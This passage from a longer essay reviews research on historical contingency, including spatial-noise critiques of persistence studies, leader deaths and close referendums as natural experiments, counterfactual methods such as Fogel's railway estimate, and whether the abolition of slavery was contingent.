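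Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested this with a simulation. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each town a value for a historical variable and a value for a modern outcome. They generated the two sets of values separately, so history had no effect on the outcome, but they made the values of nearby towns similar to a degree common in real data.

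| Size of t-statistic | Share of simulations | Expected share if towns were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 38% | 5% |
| Above 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Above 4 | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

Researchers using this simulated data would have to ignore any t-statistic below 4.4 to keep false positives down to 5 percent. Because neighbouring towns resemble each other, the 250 towns also provide only about as much information about the average town as 12 independent towns would.

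Broad geographic trends can also produce misleading correlations. Northern Italy is richer than southern Italy, so anything in Italy's past that was more common in the north will correlate with income today. Conley and Kelly took one leading result from each of 30 well-known studies and added simple controls for location, such as latitude and longitude. Ten of the 30 results were then no longer significant at the 5 percent level, even before any correction for similarity between neighbouring places.

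They also devised two tests. The *placebo test* replaces the historical variable with random noise that has the same spatial pattern, so that nearby places have similar values. The researcher repeats the analysis many times, with new noise each time. Noise can't have caused modern incomes, so if it often predicts them as well as the real variable does, the original result is unconvincing. Shuffling the real values between places would not work, because it would destroy the similarity between neighbours that causes the problem.

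The placebo test also shows how often a study's method produces a significant result from noise. The rate should be about 5 percent, but with the original studies' methods it was typically 27 percent. *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (Kelly 2021) had earlier compared 20 such studies with noise in a similar way.

The *synthetic outcome test* keeps the historical variable and replaces the modern outcome with an artificial one made only of a geographical trend and noise. If the historical variable predicts the artificial outcome as well as it predicts the real one, the study has not shown that history had any effect. Fourteen of the 30 original results failed this test at the 5 percent level.

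### What survives the correction

In their correction, Conley and Kelly first fit a smooth surface over the map to absorb broad geographical patterns. For literacy in nineteenth-century Germany, this surface explains 80 percent of the variation without any information about history. They then divide the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and treat only the blocks as independent. With four blocks, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of about 2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

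The table shows p-values for six of the 30 results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect, so lower values are stronger evidence of an effect.

| Historical cause and later outcome | Original p-value | With simple controls for location | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | Below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
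| Peru's mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave exports and income in Africa | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Germany | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| The Inquisition and income in Spain | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Only four of the 30 results remained significant at the 10 percent level, and only two of those at the 5 percent level. If history had no effect in any of the 30 cases, we would still expect three results to be significant at the 10 percent level by chance, and 1.5 at the 5 percent level. Two of the four studies, both co-written by the economist Hans-Joachim Voth, are on the Inquisition and medieval pogroms. The other two link folklore to trust and an unstable climate to the value people place on tradition. The Inquisition is the only institution among the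 four historical causes.

The remaining 30 p-values are harder to interpret. Twenty-five are below 0.5, but we would expect about 15 if none of the effects were real and the studies were a random sample. Many of the effects could therefore be real but too weak to detect individually. But the studies are not a random sample, because researchers tend to publish when they find a strong correlation, and that would also produce too many low p-values.

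Conley and Kelly stress that an effect may exist even if it is statistically insignificant. They write that the legacies of history might be large or trivial, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their correction makes real effects harder to detect. If a true effect is three times its standard error, an ordinary test will detect it about 85 percent of the time, but a test with four blocks will detect it only about 53 percent of the time. But if all 30 effects were that strong, about 16 would be expected to be significant, and only two were.

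They also tested only one result from each study and did not set out to disprove any of them. For Peru, they tested the consumption survey, not the larger dataset on children's heights. Their test therefore weakens the evidence that the mita had lasting effects, but does not overturn it.

Conley and Kelly also divided the map into regions in 27 of the studies and estimated the effect in each region, usually with fewer controls. In 18 of the 27, at least one region showed the opposite of the overall effect. A historical cause could work differently in different regions, as the Black Death apparently did in eastern and western Europe. But chance also produces reversals, so a researcher would have to explain the difference in advance.

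The right correction is still an open question. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, drawing on several outcomes instead of one. But no statistical correction can increase the number of independent historical cases.

### Designs that could settle whether a shock lasted

All the households along the mita's boundary experienced the same shock in the same part of the Andes, so studying more of them doesn't add independent cases. Researchers could instead look for a dozen old borders, far apart, where officials imposed similar rules on one side for reasons unrelated to local conditions. If the rules had no lasting effect, the side that had them should be poorer today at about half of the borders, and at 10 or more of the 12 only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that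 the borders are independent of one another, but villages along the same border don't have to be.

Measurements from a single year can't show whether an effect is fading. Suppose one side of a border is 25 percent richer than the other two centuries after a shock. The gap may have been 25 percent all along, or it may have started at 100 percent and halved every century. After another two centuries, it would still be 25 percent in the first case but about 6 percent in the second. The gap might also have appeared late, as the effect of the French reforms did. Cantoni and Yuchtman write that history's long shadow "shifts over time". Researchers therefore need a measurement from before the shock and one from each generation after it.

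Researchers should also track the institution separately from its consequences. In Peru, they would record who owned the land and what titles they held in each generation, as well as how much people consumed. If ownership became alike on both sides but incomes stayed apart, the shock would have left lasting poverty without a lasting institution. Incomes could also become alike while the institutions stayed different, since different rules can produce similar incomes.

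Researchers could repeat the analysis on false borders, for example by moving the real line 50 kilometres in each direction. They should choose the outcomes and the false borders before looking at the results. If living standards jump as much at the false borders as at the real one, the jump at the real border is no evidence that the shock had a lasting effect.

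## Can one leader or one vote change the outcome?

A president's fatal heart attack or a referendum lost by a few hundred votes changes far fewer things at once than a plague or an invasion, which may give researchers only one independent case. Such small events have little to do with a country's soil, wealth or culture, so the places they affect probably weren't already developing differently from other places. They also happen repeatedly in separate places, which is the closest history comes to a repeated experiment. If accidents this small make a large and lasting difference, the outcome was contingent on them.

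### Leaders who died in office

Countries often replace their leaders when the economy is doing badly, so growth may recover afterward for reasons unrelated to the new leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. They checked that earlier economic growth did not predict when these deaths occurred.

Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Assassins killed another 28, whom Jones and Olken excluded because unrest may have provoked the killings. For 57 of the remaining 77 deaths, they could compare average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

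Growth changes for many other reasons, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does. In simplified form, they calculated

R = (average squared change in growth around the deaths) / (squared change expected from ordinary variation)

If leaders make no difference, R should be about 1. It was 1.31, and a value that high would occur by chance 2 to 6 percent of the time, depending on the test. Moving each leader's death five years earlier in the data gave an R of only 0.84.

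They used R to estimate how much leaders differ. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and each average covered five years. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality is

√((R − 1) × 6² / 5) = √(0.31 × 36 / 5) = 1.5 percentage points a year

A leader one standard deviation above average is better than about five in six others. After ten years under such a leader, the economy would be about 16 percent larger than under an average one.

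Among autocrats, R was 1.62, which implies an effect on growth of 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. These results fit Sterelny's argument that centralised command makes a society's path more fragile.

The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, since some successors did better and others worse. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. This one case can't separate the effect of Machel's policies from the effects of the civil war or luck. *Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. It also found that average growth during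 a leader's time in office is nearly useless for measuring that leader's contribution. We can therefore be fairly confident that leaders affect growth without knowing which ones did.

### Assassins who missed

A country can grow faster without changing its institutions. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, tested directly whether a leader's death changes institutions, using assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. The attempts are not random, because people are more likely to try to kill a leader during a crisis. But once someone has fired a gun or thrown a bomb, a few inches may determine whether the leader dies. Jones and Olken could therefore compare countries whose leaders were killed with similarly troubled countries whose leaders survived.

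On average, countries moved towards democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat, compared with countries where the attempt failed, and the change lasted. This is some of the most direct evidence that a country's political institutions can depend on an accident. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

However, the comparison can't show whether an autocrat's death opened up the regime or whether surviving an attack led autocrats to tighten control. In both cases the institutions were contingent on whether the assassin succeeded, but only in the first would the death have made the country more democratic than if nobody had attacked. The finding is also an average, so it does not imply that most assassinations lead to democracy.

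### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and a sudden death may disrupt an economy no matter who takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses every leader. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome coincides with leaders' terms, then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping each term's length the same, and measure again. They repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often a random order fits the data better than the real one.

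Suppose a country grows by 4 percent a year for two years under leader A, then by 1 percent in a single year under leader B. The leaders' terms account for all the variation in growth, because growth never changes within a term. If B had come first, A's two years would have had growth of 4 and 1 percent, and the terms would account for only 25 percent of the variation. One country with two leaders proves nothing, because the real order would fit better by luck half the time. But if the real order fits better across more than 150 countries, luck is an unlikely explanation.

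The shuffling is necessary because even randomly assigned terms can seem to explain a lot. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors of large American cities, the random terms still accounted for 61 percent of the variation in employment growth, on average, and the real terms did no better. Cities have long booms and slumps, which are credited to or blamed on whoever is mayor at the time.

| Leaders and outcome | Variation matching real terms | Variation matching shuffled terms | Probability of doing as well by chance | Estimated share due to leaders |
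|---|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5% | 23% |
| Countries that switched | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% | 26% |
| Countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 51% | 0% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 4% | 18% |
| US governors, income | 16.6% | 15.4% | 24% | 16% |
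| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 43% | 7% |

The estimated share due to leaders is larger than the gap between the real and shuffled results because a shuffled order still partly overlaps with the real one. Berry and Fowler worked out how to convert the gap into the share by running the test on simulated data where they set the size of the leaders' effects.

For national leaders as a whole, their result again implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring, although they cover many of the same countries and years. The main problem with the shuffling test is that voters or rivals may remove leaders after bad years, which would make terms match the economy even if leaders had no influence on it. Berry and Fowler found this link was weak. A one-standard-deviation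 rise in growth reduced the chance of losing office the next year by only 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 19 percent.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain. Easterly and Pennings used a different statistical method and found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a significant effect. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may choose leaders of similar quality. If so, replacing one elected leader with another would change little, though replacing either with a random citizen might change a lot.

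A more serious limitation for the history of institutions is that Berry and Fowler assume leaders affect outcomes only while in office. If a founder's reform raised growth by one percentage point a year for a century, the founder's successors would all benefit equally, and the test would show little difference between them. The results are therefore good evidence that leaders have influence, but they don't show how long it lasts.

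### Referendums that nearly went the other way

Close votes let researchers follow a decision for much longer. In a study discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that were put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent.

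Freitas-Groff used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold, as Dell did with the mita's boundary. A policy that wins 50.1 percent of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.9 percent, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result. Any jump at the threshold in a policy's later chance of being in force is therefore the effect of passing. Comparing policies that won 70 percent with policies that won 30 percent wouldn't isolate this effect, because the more popular policies would probably be more likely to be in force later even if passing made no difference.

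In *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff reports that just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The gap was 100 points on the day of the vote and shrank mostly in the first few decades, as states adopted many of the policies that had failed. It then almost levelled off. The gap was more than 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

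For a large minority of the policies that narrowly failed, the vote therefore affected only the timing. But most of the policies that narrowly failed were not in force a century later.

### From close votes to a contingency score

These results can be turned into a value for Con, the share of an institution's duration that depended on the event. As an illustration, suppose a policy is in force in 80 percent of later years if it passes and 40 percent if it fails. Then

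Con = (80 − 40) / 80 = 0.5

The study's figures for the hundredth year give almost the same answer, but Con depends on the whole period. If the share of passed policies still in force fell steadily from 100 to 80 percent, they were in force for an average of 90 years out of 100. The gap between passed and failed policies averaged at least 40 points. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life at about 50 years, so if the gap fell from 100 points to 50 in the first 50 years and to 40 by year 100, it averaged at most about 60. Passing therefore added between 40 and about 60 years in force, and Con over the century was between 40/90 and 60/90, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

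The score also depends on which event we ask about. Supporters of a defeated policy can try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities where a land-conservation referendum narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than those where one narrowly passed. Without these further attempts, the two groups would have differed more in whether they later had the policy. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, if no other campaign would have replaced it. With 80 percent of passed policies in force, that gives a Con of 60/80, or 0.75.

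Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies lasted because they won people over or created their own supporters, as the theory of increasing returns would suggest. The best explanation was that people lost interest after the vote. Policies that later attracted more attention persisted somewhat less. An institution can therefore be contingent because nobody tries to change it. This kind of contingency should be weaker for institutions that people keep fighting over.

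One vote can matter much less when it decides who governs than when it decides what the law is. Caughey and colleagues (2017) compared American states that Democrats had narrowly won with states that Republicans had narrowly won. From the 1930s to the 1980s, party control had little effect on how liberal or conservative a state's policies were, but the effect has grown since. A close election may have mattered little when the parties would have governed similarly, just as replacing a leader with a similar one changes little.

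### How far the result extends

Close referendums are an unrepresentative sample of policies because they concern issues that divide voters almost equally and that someone cared about enough to put on the ballot. A very popular policy would probably pass eventually even if it failed once. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, passing a policy with more than 55 percent support had about 25 percent less effect after a century, which would reduce a 40-point gap to about 30.

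How contingent an outcome looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as present if the state had that policy or a version of it. Failed taxes and bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so whether some version passed was less contingent than how strong it was. States can also reach the same result by another route. For example, a state that rejects a ban on cages for hens might later adopt other rules that shrink its egg industry, which would reduce the vote's effect on hens even if its effect on the law lasted.

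A law can also stay on the books but have little effect. Freitas-Groff partly tested this by rating each policy's importance and using official forecasts of its cost. Important policies persisted about as much as minor ones, and dropping policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. But these checks don't measure whether officials still enforced a law or people still obeyed it 80 years later.

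The longest estimates are the least certain. Only votes held in the first quarter of the twentieth century can have a 100-year record, and the states that held them have kept the same federal constitution ever since. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years to its expected time in force. At most about 60 of those years fall in the first century after the vote, so much of the estimate comes from years that nobody has observed yet.

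### What longer records could show

If the gap keeps shrinking at its average rate over the first century, it will be about 16 points after 200 years, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it has levelled off, it will still be close to 40 points. About 100 narrow passes and 100 narrow failures with 200-year records would usually be enough to distinguish the two possibilities. Few referendums are that old, but historians could use close votes in parliaments and city councils.

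Researchers should include countries that later had a revolution, lost a war or adopted a new constitution. In the Seshat regions, continuous sets of political institutions lasted about 500 years on average. If the effect of a close vote disappeared whenever a regime fell, it would rarely last longer than that. If the effect survived, as some French reforms in the Rhineland survived Napoleon's defeat, one vote could affect a society long after the government that held it had fallen.

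Smith and Gray's *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* extends the shuffling test to pre-modern rulers and very long records. Hereditary monarchies would be especially useful, because accidents of birth and death often determined who ruled and for how long. But researchers would need to record courts, taxes and assemblies for several generations after each reign, and the test would have to allow a ruler's effects to continue under later rulers. Researchers could also collect these records after every assassination attempt on an autocrat, and compare countries where the autocrat died with countries where the autocrat survived. If the two groups had equally democratic institutions 50 years later, the success or failure of the attempt would have changed only when democracy came.

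## Can historians establish what would otherwise have happened?

Researchers can compare dozens of assassination attempts or hundreds of close referendums, but there was only one British campaign against the slave trade. To work out what would have happened without it, historians have to reason from documents, economic theory and what they know about how people behave.

Many historians refuse to say what would otherwise have happened. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that the historian E. H. Carr regarded counterfactuals as a frivolous parlour game, whereas the economist Robert Fogel recognised that any claim about a cause assumes something about what would have happened without it. Yet Carr made such assumptions himself, as the political scientist Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* Carr thought Stalin had hijacked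 the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. Historians who reject counterfactuals tend to use them anyway without saying so, which makes their assumptions harder to check.

### Rules for changing the past

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, examines them one by one:

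- **Clarity:** specify exactly what changes and which outcome it is supposed to affect.
- **Cotenability:** the principles that link the change to the outcome must be compatible with one another and with the change itself.
- **Minimal rewrite:** alter as few well-established facts as possible.
- **Theoretical consistency:** the linking principles must fit well-established theories.
- **Statistical consistency:** they must also fit well-established statistical patterns.
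- **Projectability:** they must have other implications that researchers can test.

Even a small, precise change can fail the cotenability test. Suppose someone argues that if Richard Nixon had won the close presidential election of 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. Lebow notes that a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

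The minimal-rewrite rule is the most closely tied to contingency. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can help explain an outcome, but that only small changes show the outcome was contingent. For example, Napoleon might have won at Waterloo with guided missiles, but that doesn't show that the battle was close.

Lebow also warns about long chains of reasoning. His example is an argument that if Mozart had lived to 65, his later music would have held back Romanticism, which would have weakened nationalism and prevented both world wars. If such an argument has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 3 percent chance, and with eight steps it has about a 0.4 percent chance.

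This is a good reason to distrust detailed alternative histories, but it is a weaker objection to claims of contingency. To show that an outcome depended on an event, historians need only show that the outcome would not have occurred without it, which could be true in many different alternative histories. But they still have to consider whether the outcome would have returned later. Lebow cites two historians who think that with better weather or communication, the Spanish Armada of 1588 could have landed an army and conquered England. They also think that Spain's next king would have struggled to hold his overextended empire, and that England would have freed itself fairly soon.

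Lebow considers several of the stricter criteria unworkable, because history and political science have few established laws for a counterfactual to be consistent with. During the Cold War, scholars who thought the Soviet Union was expansionist readily accepted counterfactuals that suited their theory. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and suggests mapping the alternative histories that each theory allows, which would clarify disagreements without settling them.

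Projectability offers a way to choose between theories. After the missile crisis, many American officials believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had acted more decisively at the Bay of Pigs and over Berlin. This assumed that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. But according to Lebow, Soviet evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he thought Kennedy was resolute enough to have the navy stop them. Historians could use this evidence to test the assumption behind the counterfactual.

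### American freight without railways

Fogel's work on American railways is the best-known attempt to quantify a counterfactual. According to Davis, an economic historian who reviewed Fogel's 1964 book on the subject, hardly any economic historians before 1960 doubted that railways were indispensable to American growth.

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, noted that railways could have taken most of the freight from canals by being only slightly cheaper. Their share of traffic therefore says little about how much they mattered. He proposed to measure their *social saving*:

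social saving = (cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways) − (actual cost)

Fogel studied shipments of wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. He estimated how much each region produced and consumed, then compared the cost of sending the surplus by rail and by water on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. His cost for water transport included the shipping price plus the costs of lost cargo, extra loading, wagon journeys to the waterside, slower delivery and canals freezing in winter.

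Davis reports these results as shares of gross national product (GNP):

| Shipments of farm products | Social saving |
|---|---|
| Between regions | 0.6% |
| Within regions | 2.1% to 2.8% |
| Within regions, if Americans had built more canals and better roads | 1.0% to 1.2% |

Davis summarises the book as concluding that, without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 three months later, by 31 March. This delay seems to count only the loss on shipments between regions. That loss was 0.6 percent, which would take between three and four months to make up if income per head grew by 2 percent a year. Adding the lower estimate for shipments within regions, assuming no extra canals, raises the loss to 2.7 percent and the delay to about 16 months.

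Fogel argued that his method exaggerated the importance of railways, because it forced people in the imaginary America to send the same goods between the same places as in the real one. They would have adapted, for example by farming nearer to water. Davis adds that Fogel generally chose assumptions that worked against his own conclusion. One weakness is that Fogel proposed a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but never did the calculation, and instead used the routes he assumed it would have produced.

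Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, revised the estimate with a measure of each county's access to markets. In simplified form,

market access = sum over all other counties of (population / trade cost^θ)

where θ determines how quickly trade falls as it becomes more expensive. A new railway can improve market access even in counties it doesn't pass through, because their goods can travel part of the way on it. Donaldson and Hornbeck compared counties as the network grew between 1870 and 1890 and found that land values rose by about 0.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in market access.

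Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that new canals and better roads could have prevented little of the loss. Fogel had assumed that land with access to water, which made up about 76 percent of the total value, would keep its value. But farmland was only one part of the economy, so the annual loss comes to about 3.2 percent of GNP, while Fogel's comparable figures give 2.7 percent. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year, the loss of the railways would have set it back about 19 months by their estimate and 16 by Fogel's.

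The true effect could be considerably larger. *Spotlight*, a page on the economist Martin Rotemberg's research, explains that Fogel's method assumes additional production elsewhere in the economy is worth roughly what it costs. If firms charge high markups or cannot borrow enough to expand, additional production is worth more than it costs. Cheaper transport then brings further gains that the social saving omits, so Fogel's estimate is no longer an upper limit.

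The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different objection, which Tetlock and Belkin use to illustrate cotenability. Fogel had suggested that without railways, Americans might have developed the internal combustion engine earlier. Elster replied that any theory of invention that predicts cars in America 50 years early should also predict railways there. Virmajoki answers that we can imagine removing the railways without changing our theories.

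Whether historians must explain how an alternative could have come about depends on the question. To measure how much railways contributed to income, they can reasonably remove railways without explaining why nobody built them. To decide whether railways were contingent, they need a plausible way for history to have gone without them, which Fogel did not offer. His estimate suggests that American growth depended less on railways than historians had thought, but it doesn't show how easily America could have ended up without them.

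### How experts judge what might have been

Most counterfactuals about institutions rely on judgement rather than on data such as freight rates. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics make such judgements. Some of these experts were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred explanations that left little unresolved. They were more likely than the others to reject *close-call counterfactuals*, which claim that a small change would have led to a radically different outcome.

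This could mean that theory makes experts dismiss real possibilities, or that experts without a theory are too easily impressed by accidents. The experiments suggest that both errors occur. Lebow describes one about the Cuban missile crisis, which put two questions to foreign policy experts:

- At what point did some kind of peaceful ending become inevitable?
- At what point did all the more violent endings become impossible?

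The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so the two questions should have the same answer. Yet the experts saw substantially more contingency when they thought about the violent endings, even though the questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire.

Describing the alternatives in more detail can make the inconsistency worse. Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending a 70 percent chance on a particular day, which leaves 30 percent for violence. Asked separately about particular kinds of violence, the same expert might give 15 percent to an air strike alone, 15 percent to an invasion, 10 percent to fighting over Berlin and 5 percent to nuclear war. These add up to 45 percent, which brings the total for all endings to 115 percent. Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the more likely they were to assign too much probability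 to too many of them.

A historian who has spent years imagining how an event could have gone differently will therefore tend to overstate its contingency, while one who favours a general law will tend to understate it. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both kinds of question and adjusting the answers until they are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

Checking historians' accuracy requires questions with known answers. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the *American Historical Review*, proposes testing historians on *retrodiction*, which means predicting what unseen evidence about the past will show. For example, Britain's National Archives keeps many government documents closed for 20 years. Historians could publish predictions about a closed file, with a level of confidence for each, and score them when the file opens. Organisers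 could also hold tournaments using recently released documents that the participants had not read.

Retrodiction, unlike counterfactual history, concerns things that really happened. But a historian who claims that a government would have acted differently under another minister relies on beliefs about what its members wanted, and researchers can test those beliefs by asking the historian to predict what closed files contain. A historian whose predictions are repeatedly wrong deserves less trust about what the government would otherwise have done.

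Forecasting studies suggest that many historians would be bad at judging what would otherwise have happened. Gill and colleagues report that social scientists were no more accurate than a sample of ordinary Americans at predicting how the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic would affect depression, prejudice and political polarisation. In earlier forecasting tournaments, experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than random guessing, and those who drew on many ideas did slightly better. Hardly anyone has tested whether the same holds for predictions about the past, so the answer is unknown.

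### What contemporaries noticed

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether living through an event makes people better at recognising a turning point, using 1,952,029 American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979. Government historians later chose only 1,723 of them for the official published record of American foreign policy.

Risi and colleagues scored how important each cable seemed to its author, using 22 features such as its secrecy and whether it required the attention of the president or secretary of state. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, using data that included each cable's text and whether historians later chose it. They then used both methods to predict which 1979 cables the historians would choose.

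| Method | Correctly predicted | Wrongly predicted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' apparent view of importance | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Historians chose about 2 percent of the 770 cables whose writers seemed to consider them most important. That is roughly 40 times the rate for cables picked at random, so the writers had some foresight, but they missed 90 percent of the cables that historians chose. One cable that the model ranked very low, about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, looked like routine administration at the time.

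These figures probably understate how good foresight was. Of the model's 173 wrong predictions, 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had predicted correctly, and the historians may have needed only one cable on each subject. A cable can also be chosen for an official record without having changed what happened next. Even so, the result complicates Capoccia and Kelemen's advice that historians of critical junctures document the options people considered at the time. Documents from the time are a poor guide to which choices mattered, even though they show which choices people thought they had.

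### Why the abolition of slavery might have been contingent

Slavery was legal in most large societies for thousands of years. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free about 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies and pay their owners £20 million. By 1888 slavery was illegal throughout the Americas.

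In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. Organised opposition to slavery was extremely rare before the eighteenth century, and slavery was still making slaveholders rich when the campaign began. The movement grew out of a small religious group, the Quakers, and campaigners such as Benjamin Lay spent decades trying to persuade those in Pennsylvania to give up slaveholding before they turned against it. Britain then used its navy and diplomacy to push other countries towards abolition. MacAskill thinks that without this movement, legal slavery might plausibly have survived into the modern industrial world.

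He draws on *Moral Capital* (2006), in which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why Britons who had long disliked slavery did so little about it until the 1780s. Brown attributes the change to the American Revolution, when Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and so made slavery a test of national virtue. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to restore its moral reputation, and evangelical Christians found that the cause won support for their wider religious aims. Brown concludes that the antislavery movement could easily never have happened.

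How well this argument meets Tetlock and Belkin's criteria depends on which event we change. Thomas Clarkson took up the cause after writing a prize essay at Cambridge in 1785 and became its chief investigator. Removing him is a small and precise change, but Quakers had already petitioned Parliament in 1783, so others might have done his work more slowly. Removing the American Revolution would probably have had a greater effect, but it changes much more of history. The empire would have kept both Virginia's slaveholders, who would have strengthened the opposition to abolition, and Pennsylvania's Quakers, who would have strengthened the campaign for it.

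Reversing a close vote would have required a much smaller change. In 1796 a bill to end the slave trade failed in the House of Commons by 74 votes to 70, so it would have passed if three members had switched sides. The House of Lords might well have blocked it anyway. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, so the defeat affected only the timing of the ban. But British ships carried several hundred thousand more people into slavery in the intervening years.

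In 1832 Virginia's House of Delegates voted 73 to 58 against a motion in favour of legislating for abolition. After this defeat, by contrast, Virginia never again came as close to peaceful abolition, and slavery there ended with the Civil War. Two votes cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a narrow defeat matters less when the movement behind the measure is still growing.

### Whether economic change would have ended slavery

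The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that industry then outgrew the slave colonies. After American independence, the West Indian planters faced worn-out soil, a sugar glut and foreign competition, while British manufacturers wanted cheaper sugar and wider markets. In this account, the campaigners succeeded because slavery no longer served powerful economic interests.

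Seymour Drescher attacked this explanation in *Econocide* (1977). His trade figures show that the West Indies were at least as important to British commerce just before 1807 as they had been before the American Revolution. Britain had also recently captured Trinidad and Demerara, which had plenty of uncultivated fertile land. This means Parliament stopped the supply of enslaved workers to an industry that was profitable and had room to grow.

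Davis credits Alfred Conrad and John Meyer with showing in the 1950s that slavery in the American South was profitable before the Civil War, a finding that later research supported. He infers that slavery might have lasted until the 1940s without the war.

Drescher's evidence is strong against the claim that Britain abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable. But industrialisation may still have undermined slavery politically, by creating towns full of wage earners who could read, organise and sign petitions. More than 10,000 people in Manchester, a town of about 50,000, signed a petition against the slave trade in the winter of 1787–88, and about 390,000 people across Britain signed such petitions in 1792. If industrial towns generally produce movements like this, abolition may have been convergent even though planters were still making money.

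Morris's theory of energy and values leads to the same conclusion, since he thinks fossil-fuel societies need mobile, educated workers. Every industrial country has outlawed slavery. But most did so while Britain, and later other powers, were pressing for abolition, so they are not independent cases.

Some evidence suggests that industry and forced labour can coexist. Enslaved workers made iron at the Tredegar works in Richmond, Virginia. In 1944 Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them brought by force, and many worked in its factories. The Soviet Union also used prison labour on a huge scale while it industrialised. These cases show that an industrial state can exploit forced labour for years, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so for centuries, because Germany's system ended with its defeat in 1945 and the Soviet Union dismantled much of its own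 after Stalin died.

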